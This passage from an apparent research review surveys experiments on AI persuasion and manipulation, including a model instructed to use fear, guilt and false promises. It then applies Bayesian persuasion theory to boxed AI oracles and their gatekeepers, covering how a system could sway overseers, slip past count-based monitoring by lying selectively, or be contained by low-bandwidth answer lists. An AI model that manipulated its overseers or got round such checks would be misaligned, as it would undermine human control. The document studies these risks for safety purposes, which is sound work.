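### True answers and false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong associations with changes of opinion. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

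Liu and colleagues tested false persuasion directly with a quiz. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers went along with Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 46% when it argued for the wrong one, compared with 85% and 35% for human persuaders.

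Truth had less of an advantage than this suggests, because the quiz takers already knew many of the answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude's honest arguments raised this to 82%, and its dishonest ones lowered it to 55%, so the dishonest arguments moved scores at least as far as the honest ones. Scores had more room to fall than to rise, so the comparison can't show that lies are more persuasive, but it does show that arguing for wrong answers didn't make Claude much less persuasive.

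People resist persuasion better when they know something about the subject. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the first question students discussed with the AI was one on which they had been very confident. When the AI disagreed with them, it won them over 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. This difference disappeared on the questions where students had been least sure. Most people haven't memorised the statistics behind UK policy, so they probably hear a policy argument much as these students heard the AI on the questions they were least sure about.

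People could also learn from experience that a chatbot is unreliable, if somebody told them when it had been wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth question, an AI that had been right four times could talk 67% of them out of a correct answer, while one that had been wrong four times could do so with only 21%. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the quiz, Claude's lead over humans also shrank, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point per question, mostly because people stopped following it towards wrong answers.

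An oracle's overseers might therefore learn to distrust bad advice about things they can soon check. They would learn much less about whether to trust a forecast for 2040 or a claim that a new design is safe, though these are the kinds of answers they might most want from a very capable system.

### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three studies of opinions, 2,782 people rated their policies again, five to ten months after the conversation. The table shows the average effects for these same people at both times.

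| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (pp) | Effect at follow-up (pp) | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI was still 1.5 pp more persuasive than the humans, and the confidence interval for that difference excludes zero. The AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but the human figure is too uncertain to establish that AI persuasion is more durable. If the humans had also kept 14%, their remaining effect would have been 1.0 pp, well inside their confidence interval.

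The follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, although there had been a reason to expect it to. A stream of long, instant messages leaves people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the main studies.

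Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't be mere politeness towards the researchers, which is convincing for the 1.9 percentage points that lasted. The 11 points that disappeared could have been real changes of mind that wore off, or partly a wish to be agreeable after a long chat, and the follow-up can't separate the two. But politeness doesn't easily explain the AI's lead, since people had as much reason to be polite about a human partner.

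How much the decay matters depends on when the person has to act. A 12.9-point shift that is mostly gone by the following summer may not decide an election, but it could be enough to sway a gatekeeper who can open the box during the conversation. That is another reason to make people wait before they carry out a drastic request. The effect may also never have time to fade in someone who talks to the same chatbot every day, though the study tested single conversations on each policy, not repeated ones.

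### Who was listening

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part, and Prolific workers earned about £12 an hour. The researchers therefore paid for reach and attention, the first two links in the chain from output to outcome. It is hard to hold most people's attention for fourteen minutes without paying them. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined, divided by traits such as age, politics and knowledge of the issue. But all of these subgroups consisted of volunteers, and people who would never join such a conversation may react differently.

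The persuaders were also strangers. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that no debater in the study had, so the AI's lead may not extend to people the listener knows. The chat program also handicapped the human debaters a little, because they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied and couldn't paste in prepared text. The researchers had to block pasting so that nobody could use an AI's answer. The study included no salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and nobody spoke aloud.

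Participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine, or that it had instructions to persuade them. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, existing evidence indicates that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them may work better, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that this reduced its effect. The overseers of a boxed AI would know from the start that it was a machine, and probably that it might try to influence them.

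Earlier research on whether AI is more persuasive than humans is more mixed. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined studies comparing the two and concluded that language models can match human persuaders. They estimated that about three quarters of the variation between studies reflected real differences in circumstances rather than chance. One such circumstance may be how much the AI is allowed to write, since this determined whether the same AI beat champion debaters or tied with them in the throttling experiment.

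A model's success at one kind of persuasion may also be a weak predictor of its success at another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. The tests included arguing for an opinion, talking a simulated person into donating money and tricking one into saying a codeword. Seven models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between the tests' rankings of the models was only 0.25, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The rankings differed partly because some models refused the manipulative tasks, so a low score could mean unwillingness rather than inability. The tests used programs in place of human listeners and judges, so they don't cast doubt on the measured shifts in human opinion. They do suggest that those shifts may not measure a model's general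 ability to persuade.

The subject matter also limits what the results show. Participants gave up nothing by agreeing more strongly with a policy, and nobody in the three studies had promised colleagues to hold out or faced punishment for giving in. In a fourth experiment, the AI also raised more in charitable donations than canvassers did, but participants were giving away only a share of a £1 bonus. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who initially agreed less. It was 8.7 pp among people a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, and 3.7 pp among those three quarters of the way up. However, people who start low have more room to move, and someone who mildly dislikes a policy is much easier to persuade than someone who has firmly decided to say no.

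## Do people act on what a chatbot persuades them of?

Moving a slider on a survey takes a second and doesn't commit anyone to anything. The councillor who read the argument about the old bridge could move hers a long way and still say nothing at the meeting. To find out whether chatbots can get people to act, researchers have to end the conversation by asking them to do something, such as sign a petition or give up money.

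### Real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, did this with 14,779 UK adults. They randomly assigned each person to one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. The participant then talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to get a signature without revealing this aim. As in the policy experiments, a control group had a neutral chat instead.

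Anyone willing to sign then went to a separate website, entered their full name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. The second experiment used some different petitions, some newer models and new persuasion strategies, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI had become better at getting people to sign in those six months.

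The conversations had less effect on more demanding acts. People in the first experiment received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation. Talking to the persuasive AI raised the share they gave by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p. They could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 more times on average, worth about 7p, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded.

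Finally, participants could redirect the money they had raised from the petition's organisation to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The persuasive conversation made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. Neither choice cost them anything, since they couldn't keep the money. The measures aren't strictly comparable, and the AI was arguing mainly for a signature, but the larger effects were on the acts that took little money or effort.

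### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots best at changing opinions also collected the most petition signatures. Their first experiment had 15 combinations of AI model and type of instruction, and the correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

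The difference between changing opinions and changing actions is clearest when models give people information about the issue. In the first experiment, models told to do this raised support by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.07 for models with other instructions. But both groups raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, giving information was again among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst for signing, at 16.2 percentage points.

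The most effective strategy for getting people to sign, with an effect of 23.7 percentage points, was to let the model choose among all the other strategies during the conversation. Helping people plan when and how they would sign came next at 21.2 points, followed by getting them to make increasingly specific promises at 20.6 points. Strategies that made people feel they had learned more also changed opinions more, but they didn't produce more signatures.

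The two correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies' effects on signing also differed by only 7.5 percentage points from best to worst, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. The results for information are more convincing because they were in the same direction in both experiments. All of these results compare strategies, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign than people whose opinions didn't.

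If action depends less on information than opinion does, a word limit might be less effective at preventing a chatbot from influencing people's actions than their opinions. Throttling an AI reduced its effect on opinions, probably because it could make fewer claims. But a chatbot needs very few words to ask someone when they plan to sign a petition, or to remind them that they said they cared. This is a guess, because nobody has throttled the AI in a petition experiment.

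### Mobilising supporters and converting opponents

Most of the opinion change occurred among people who had not supported the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Someone who already wants to ban cages for pigs may never have come across a petition about it, and a seven-minute chat gives them a chance to sign and some encouragement. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition has changed their mind a lot but still has no reason to sign.

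Hackenburg and colleagues checked that this wasn't just because supporters' answers were already near the top of the scale. But the analysis was exploratory, and in the first experiment they counted only people who scored above 5 out of 7 as supporters, so the other group included people who were neutral or mildly in favour. If it was harder to get this mixed group to act, it was probably harder still with firm opponents.

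Chatbots can get some opponents of a position to say they support it. In the policy conversations with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of these people must have started just below the midpoint, so a small change in their view was enough to count as support.

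A system might therefore work in two stages, first persuading an opponent and then asking for the act. Suppose it converts half of a policy's opponents and can then get one supporter in five to sign. If converts behave like old supporters, one opponent in ten will sign. But converts may be less committed than old supporters. The request would also have to come soon, because most of the change in opinion wears off within months. Nobody has tested the second stage on people who had just changed sides.

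These results are only partly reassuring about a system whose goals its reader opposes. An overseer who thinks that releasing an AI would be a disaster resembles the non-supporters, and a conversation might soften her view without making her do anything. An overseer who already pities the machine, or thinks the rules are excessive, is more like the supporter who had not got round to signing. Even firm views do not guarantee that an overseer will refuse. Yudkowsky's five opponents in the AI-box games all favoured boxing, and three of them released him, although they talked for much longer than seven minutes and knew that no real AI would be released.

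A system could also avoid opposition by influencing a choice that someone is making anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers pick an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When readers used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. When a chatbot recommended books and tried to persuade readers to pick sponsored ones, 61.2% did. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but didn't try to persuade readers, only 26.8% chose one.

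The researchers then offered everybody $1 instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so the chatbot had changed which book people took without making them value owning a book more highly. Many of them had probably never heard of most of the titles and had no reason to resist persuasion. People who ask an oracle which of two designs to build may also know little about the options and have little reason to resist its answer.

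Warning shoppers and labelling the sponsored books lowered the chatbot's success rate to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions lowered it more, to 40.7%, but also reduced the share of people who reported noticing bias from 22% to 15%. A system that has to avoid suspicion may therefore have to give up some influence.

### Raising money

The AI had a much larger effect on donations when the aim was to raise money than in the petition experiments, where its main aim was to get a signature. For their final experiment with canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for this charity between 2016 and 2023, so the task was familiar to them, except that they had to type. Eighteen canvassers competed against Anthropic's Claude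 Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what donations achieve.

Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21p), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The AI led the canvassers by 6.0 points in the share of people who gave anything and by 12.9 points in how much donors gave. This is consistent with the petition results, since the AI seems to have done more to raise donations from willing people than to win over unwilling ones.

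About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants a new £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving. The difference between them was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so a small lasting advantage is possible.

### Manipulation in three countries

The petition and donation experiments used causes that many people admire. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Google DeepMind studied less benign influence. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

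Participants first gave an opinion by rating a policy, dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or stating a preference between two food supplements. One group then talked to DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false promises. A second group talked to the same model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group read cards that argued for one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and received two offers.

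The first offer cost no money. People could sign a petition anonymously, or consult an adviser about their investments or supplement. In the second, they could donate a small bonus to a campaign group, stake it on the investments they had chosen or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but didn't tell participants until the end.

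| Outcome | Public policy: cards / manipulative AI | Finance: cards / manipulative AI | Health: cards / manipulative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, among people who started on the other side | 31% / 49% | 35% / 65% | 46% / 55% |
| Accepted the free offer | 34% / 40% | 17% / 20% | 20% / 21% |
| Committed some of the bonus | 12% / 15% | 52% / 62% | 10% / 11% |

The AI was better than the cards at getting people to switch sides on all three subjects, by a statistically significant margin. Its advantage was significant only in public policy for the free offer, and only in finance for the bonus. Action changed less than opinion in every column, though the rows aren't perfectly comparable because the first covers only people who had started on the other side.

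Finance may be the exception among decisions about money because participants were not giving any away. They could double their stake or lose half of it, so someone who trusted the advice had a selfish reason to invest. They were also backing an allocation they had chosen themselves, so the result partly measures their confidence in it. In health, the model seems to have communicated poorly. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards on medical topics were partly responsible.

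The manipulative instructions changed the AI's behaviour more than the participants'. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when it was told not to deceive. Yet the manipulative version did significantly better in only three of 12 comparisons, all of them about opinions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more changes of opinion. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the results, since the AI may have turned to fear when somebody was already resisting. Another language model counted the tactics. It was accurate on clear examples but matched human judgements on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

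Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to accept both offers in policy and health, although their existing opinions were less likely to grow stronger. Predicting action from opinion alone would therefore have put the countries in the wrong order. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the people who had talked to the AI with those who had read cards, so the difference in acceptance may reflect a greater general willingness to accept such offers rather than the AI's influence.

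### What nobody has tested

All the acts in these experiments were cheap, quick and legal, and most people would approve of them or at least not mind. Participants signed petitions, gave away at most a few pounds, clicked on a screen, chose a book or asked to see an adviser.

Researchers have tested a few weightier requests. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured whether middle-school girls received a vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Vaccinating a child is a real medical decision, but it is also one that doctors encourage.

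*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing harmful influence. It concerns romance-baiting, a scam in which a stranger builds an emotional relationship by text before exploiting it. For seven days, 22 people exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was an AI. Participants complied 46% of the time when the AI asked them to do a task and 18% of the time when the human did. With so few participants, a few different decisions could have changed these rates substantially. But a week of building trust is a better model of a long relationship with a chatbot than a seven-minute conversation about pigs.

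None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot can get people to risk their savings or safety, hide something from colleagues or break a promise to an employer. Releasing a boxed AI could involve all of these at once. The small effects on donations and clicking in the first petition experiment suggest that chatbots would be less persuasive when people have more to lose, but we can't use a trend between 3p clicks and £4 bonuses to predict what people would do when their careers are at stake.

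Ethics is the main reason for this gap. Akbulut and colleagues say that researchers can't defend causing real harm to people in an experiment, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on human subjects. They used imaginary funds and small bonuses instead. Consent is also difficult to get, because warning people that a chatbot will try to make them betray their employer puts them on guard, but without the warning they haven't really agreed to take part.

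Staging a dangerous request would only partly solve the problem. People in a study usually assume that the researchers won't let anything terrible happen, so they might agree to something they would refuse at work. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of its results, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She adds that the company is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Those tests would still measure what people come to believe, so most of the evidence about dangerous acts will probably have to come from real cases, which have no control group.

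## How much influence can a few possible messages carry?

Almost all the chatbots in these experiments could write whole sentences. The best guide to channels that allow only a few possible messages is *Bayesian persuasion*, a branch of economic theory. It studies a sender who influences a receiver only by choosing what information she gets. The receiver is perfectly rational. She knows how the sender chose the information, and she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief.

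### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the theory with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She cares equally about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she convicts when guilt is more than 50% likely. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. The prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds, but he decides which tests to run and which questions to ask witnesses, and the judge sees those choices.

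With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody, because 30% is below her threshold. After a perfect investigation, she would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with a flawed test that always reports "guilty" for guilty defendants and also does so for three in seven innocent ones. With 100 defendants, it works like this:

1. All 30 guilty defendants get a "guilty" report.
2. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 30 get a "guilty" report (3/7 of 70) and 40 get an "innocent" report.
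3. Half of the 60 "guilty" reports are true, so each one makes the judge 50% sure of guilt, and she convicts.
4. All 40 "innocent" reports are true, and she acquits.

One bit has raised the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, even though the judge reasons correctly and knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

She is no worse off either. Without the test, she gives 70 correct verdicts out of 100 and lets 30 guilty people go. With it, she still gives 70 correct verdicts but convicts 30 innocent people. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains that information can't reduce a rational receiver's expected payoff because she can always ignore it. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the test, which harms the innocent defendants.

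### Beliefs have to average out

The test leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and 0% sure in the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her starting belief, or *prior*. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the average must always equal the prior, and that this is the only restriction the judge's rationality puts on the sender. The two must be equal because a judge who expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average should be more suspicious already.

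Under this rule, the prosecutor can win convictions in at most 60% of cases (0.3/0.5), because every conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5 and the beliefs can average only 0.3. In a decision of this kind, the sender's best chance of success is the prior divided by the threshold. If a rational gatekeeper thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that releasing an AI is safe, and wants to be 99% sure before releasing it, she should expect to be convinced at most about 0.1% of the time.

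More bandwidth wouldn't raise that figure. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender never needs more messages than the receiver has possible actions, because any two messages that lead to the same action can be merged into one. A gatekeeper who can only release the AI or keep it in has two actions. If she is perfectly rational, and the sender knows her prior and her threshold, the sender can't persuade her more often with a two-hour conversation than with a well-designed yes or no. Her low prior and high threshold protect her, and restricting the sender to a yes or no adds no further protection.

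### What another message is worth

Limits on output matter more when the receiver has several options. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2026) study a sender who has only *k* possible messages, such as a loan officer who must give each borrower one of the bank's fixed grades. Each message leaves the receiver with a particular belief, so the sender can choose up to *k* beliefs, as long as they average to the prior. The sender's *value* is the highest average payoff available with *k* messages.

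Aybas and Turkel prove that when a sender has *k* messages, one more adds at most 2/(*k* − 1) times the current value, counting the sender's worst outcome as zero. A third message can at most triple the value, and a fourth can at most double it. An eleventh adds at most 22%, and a 1,025th adds at most 0.2%.

The bound follows from merging two messages. In the best rule with *k* + 1 messages, the two that contribute least to the sender's payoff together contribute at most 2/(*k* + 1) of it. If the sender merges them, *k* messages remain and the sender keeps at least (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1) of the payoff. The best payoff with *k* + 1 messages is therefore at most (*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1) times the best payoff with *k*, which is an increase of at most 2/(*k* − 1) of the smaller payoff.

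Multiplying the bounds together shows that eight messages could be worth up to 28 times as much as two. The actual gain depends on the decision, and Aybas and Turkel calculate it exactly for one class of decisions, which they call belief-threshold games. In these games, the receiver can do nothing or take one of several risky actions, each suited to a different state of the world. She takes a risky action only if she is sure enough that its state is the true one. The sender wants her to take a risky action but doesn't care which.

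Suppose a machine has one of four faults, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each fault needs a different repair. An engineer orders a repair only if she is at least 95% sure it is the right one. The maker of a diagnostic program earns a fee for every repair, so it designs the program to get as many repairs ordered as possible.

Under Aybas and Turkel's theorem, the sender can get an action every time if the total probability of the *k* likeliest states reaches the threshold. Otherwise, the sender has to use one message for "do nothing", and the chance of an action is the total probability of the *k* − 1 likeliest states divided by the threshold.

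| Possible messages | Total for the *k* likeliest faults | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7, below 0.95 | 0.4 / 0.95 = 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.9, below 0.95 | 0.7 / 0.95 = 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.0, above 0.95 | 1 |

With two messages, the program can recommend only the most common repair. Out of 1,000 machines, 400 need that repair, and the program recommends it for all of them. It also recommends the repair for 21 machines with other faults, so the recommendation is correct 95% of the time. If the program made any more mistakes, the engineer would not act on the recommendation. With four messages, the program can name the fault.

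The third message adds 0.32 and the fourth adds 0.26, well below the 0.84 and 0.74 that the general bound allows. The bound becomes exact in the limit when the four faults are equally likely and the engineer insists on near certainty. Three messages then produce a repair half the time, and a fourth doubles that rate because the program no longer has to reserve a message for "do nothing".

The narrow channel limits the program's influence partly because the engineer is cautious. If she were willing to order a repair when only 70% sure, two messages would be enough for the program to get a repair every time. But the narrow channel also makes the program less useful to her. With two or three messages, every recommendation leaves her only just sure enough to act on it, so on average she gains nothing from having the program. With four, she learns the truth and always orders the right repair.

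### Noisy channels and many decisions

A channel can also be narrow because it garbles messages. The *capacity* of a channel is the largest average number of bits per use that it can carry reliably over many uses. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) shows that capacity is the only property of the channel that matters when the same kind of decision comes up many times, because the sender can encode messages about many decisions together.

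In their example, a firm wants investors to fund as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they have to be at least 7/8 sure a project is good before they invest. With a yes-or-no message for each project, the firm gets 57% of them funded. If the firm has only half as many messages as projects, it could ignore half the projects and get 29% funded. It does better by sending one message about each pair, saying "good" always if both projects are good, one time in six if only one is, and never if both are bad. Each project in a recommended pair is then 7/8 likely to be good, and 33% of projects get funded. By grouping more and more projects together, the firm can get close to 52% funded.

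So halving the number of messages reduces the firm's success only from 57% to 52%. A yes or no can carry up to one bit, but the firm's best rule for a single project reduces the investors' uncertainty by only about 0.69 bits, and the prosecutor's test reduces the judge's by only about 0.28 bits. If the prosecutor could report on thousands of cases at once, he could get convictions in nearly 60% of them with little more than a quarter of a bit per defendant.

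Noise also gives less protection over many uses than over one. Suppose the channel reverses a quarter of the messages at random. After one message about one project, investors can't be more than 75% sure that the project is good, so they never invest. If the firm has a great many projects and sends one message per project, it can build in enough redundancy to get about 30% of them funded.

This requires the sender to know about all the projects in advance, and the investors to work out what the whole series of messages implies about each project. A chatbot that answers one question, loses its memory and then gets an unrelated question can't coordinate its answers in this way.

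### What if the reader doesn't trust the system?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's results depend on several things being in place before the message arrives. The judge is in court, paying attention, with two verdicts to choose from and a threshold for each. A later review, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), separates persuasion from the two other ways of influencing people, which are changing their incentives and making something easier for them to do. The receiver's preferences stay fixed throughout, so the theory doesn't cover an AI that makes its gatekeeper pity it or want its company.

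The prosecutor also can't lie. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggested using the theory to study how people could learn from a persuasive AI. One commenter replied that the expert in the theory must tell the truth and only chooses which parts to reveal, whereas the bigger challenge with AI is getting it to be truthful.

Without that commitment, the prosecutor's influence can disappear. If he could report whatever he liked, he would report "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everybody. His test convinces her only because it clears 40 people out of 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender without commitment can never do better than one with it, so 60% is the most any prosecutor could get from this judge.

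Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study partially trusted reports, which the sender can influence some of the time. They find that increasing the chance of influence can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) describes the same model, in which the receiver can't tell whether a given report is genuine.

In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor can replace the test result in 20% of cases, and always replaces it with "guilty". He can compensate by choosing a test that accuses two in seven innocent people instead of three. After his tampering, three in seven innocent people still get a "guilty" report, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants. This works if he can tamper with at most 3/7 of cases, or about 43%. Above that limit, even a perfect test leaves too many false accusations for the judge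 to convict on a "guilty" report, so convictions drop to zero. A reader who somewhat distrusts a chatbot may therefore be as easy to influence as one who trusts it completely, if its designers have allowed for her distrust.

Readers can sometimes make a sender keep to a rule by checking the results. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender who can withhold test results but not fake them may still do as well as one committed to a rule. This holds if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that the sender likes no better than any outcome of the original plan. A judge, for example, can acquit whenever she suspects that the prosecutor is hiding something. But *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that a sender may do worse than a committed one if he can privately run more tests and choose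 which results to disclose. Both papers concern evidence that the receiver can verify. A mathematical proof from a chatbot could be such evidence, but a bare yes or no gives the reader nothing to verify.

*Credible Persuasion* (2022) deals with receivers who can see how often the sender uses each message but not how the messages relate to the truth. Suppose a prosecutor values all convictions equally and has to report "guilty" for exactly 60% of defendants. He gains nothing by changing which defendants get that report. A prosecutor who wanted particular people convicted could report them as guilty in place of others without changing the count. So overseers who monitor how often a chatbot answers "yes" could catch one that wants more yeses, but would miss one that gives false answers on the questions it cares about while keeping the count the same.

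Credit ratings are a real case in which readers misjudged how a short list of labels was assigned. Aybas and Turkel cite a study by Griffin and Tang of one rating agency's internal data on 916 complex debt securities issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, 75.5% of each deal had the top rating, AAA, although the agency's model supported only 63.4%. Among deals issued before April 2007, only 1.3% of the AAA portions met the agency's published standard. Aybas and Turkel think this fits their theory, in which the sender stretches the favourable category as far as the receiver will tolerate, though an investor who believed the published standard would have trusted the AAA label too much.

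### What if the reader makes mistakes?

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to many kinds of faulty reasoning. A mistake can help either side. The table works through the courtroom example for four kinds of error-prone judge, assuming that the prosecutor knows which kind he faces and designs his test accordingly.

| Judge | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
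|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 60% | 70% |
| Changes her mind only 80% as much as she should | 54.5% | 75.5% |
| Thinks 20% of defendants are guilty | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Thinks 40% of defendants are guilty | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| Believes every report completely | 100% | 30% |

The judges who are too stubborn or too trusting of defendants do better than the rational one, because the prosecutor has to give them better evidence. The last two judges would do better to ignore the prosecutor, since they would be right 70% of the time if they acquitted everybody. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds the same pattern in a more general setting. Naivety hurts receivers who overestimate how often they and the sender want the same action, and helps those who underestimate it.

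The prosecutor also has to know about the judge's mistake. His usual test leaves a rational judge exactly at her threshold of 50%. If he uses it on a judge who changes her mind only 80% as much as she should, she reaches only 46% and acquits everybody. A real sender may also be unsure of the receiver's prior or of what she values, as *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) points out. The sender can be safer by aiming well above the threshold, but that means making fewer false claims and persuading less often.

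A sender can also gain by sending information in several steps if the receiver updates beliefs in a systematically distorted way. Azrieli and Das (2025) show this in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, and note that it never helps against a rational receiver, who ends up with the same belief either way. Limiting a chatbot to a single reply could therefore protect some readers even if it made no difference to a rational one.

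The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues were much easier to persuade than the theory allows. If their 95% confidence was accurate, about five in 100 of their answers would be wrong. A rational student switches only when the other answer seems at least as likely, so at least half of the AI's objections would have to be right. With only five wrong answers to object to, the AI could talk students out of about five of the 95 correct ones, or roughly 5%. In the experiment, 17% switched after a one-line assertion and 42% after a conversation. Some students may have been less sure than they claimed. They also didn't know how the AI decided which side to argue, and may have assumed that it was trying to help them.

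## Is a system safe if it can only choose answers from a fixed list?

Restricting a sender to a short list of answers doesn't stop it from influencing a decision. For example, a prosecutor with two possible messages can get 60% of defendants convicted. The restriction might still prevent something worse, such as an AI persuading people to release it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the low-bandwidth oracle for this purpose.

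### Leaving out the dangerous answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about how persuasive an AI could be instead of trying to estimate it. Their imaginary oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and has at least one possible output that would eventually lead to its release. If it could send anything, it would send that output. They argue that a design safe under these assumptions should also be safe for weaker systems.

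The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a fixed list, and its designers leave out anything that might get it released. For a single question, this is enough to contain the oracle if every answer on the list would leave it in its box. Even if it knows which words would free it, it can't send them. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the oracle stays in its box whichever answer it picks.

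The hard part is making the list. Designers can write out all the answers and check each one. The most extreme list has only "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either would free the oracle. Alternatively, designers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter. That lets the oracle answer many more questions, but nobody knows that length.

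A list with more precise answers is more useful but harder to make safe. Suppose an oracle answers with a number between −5 and 5, and 2.5 is the only answer that would lead somebody to do something disastrous. An oracle limited to whole numbers has 11 possible answers and can't say 2.5, but allowing one decimal place gives it 101 possible answers, including 2.5.

### Safe answers in dangerous combinations

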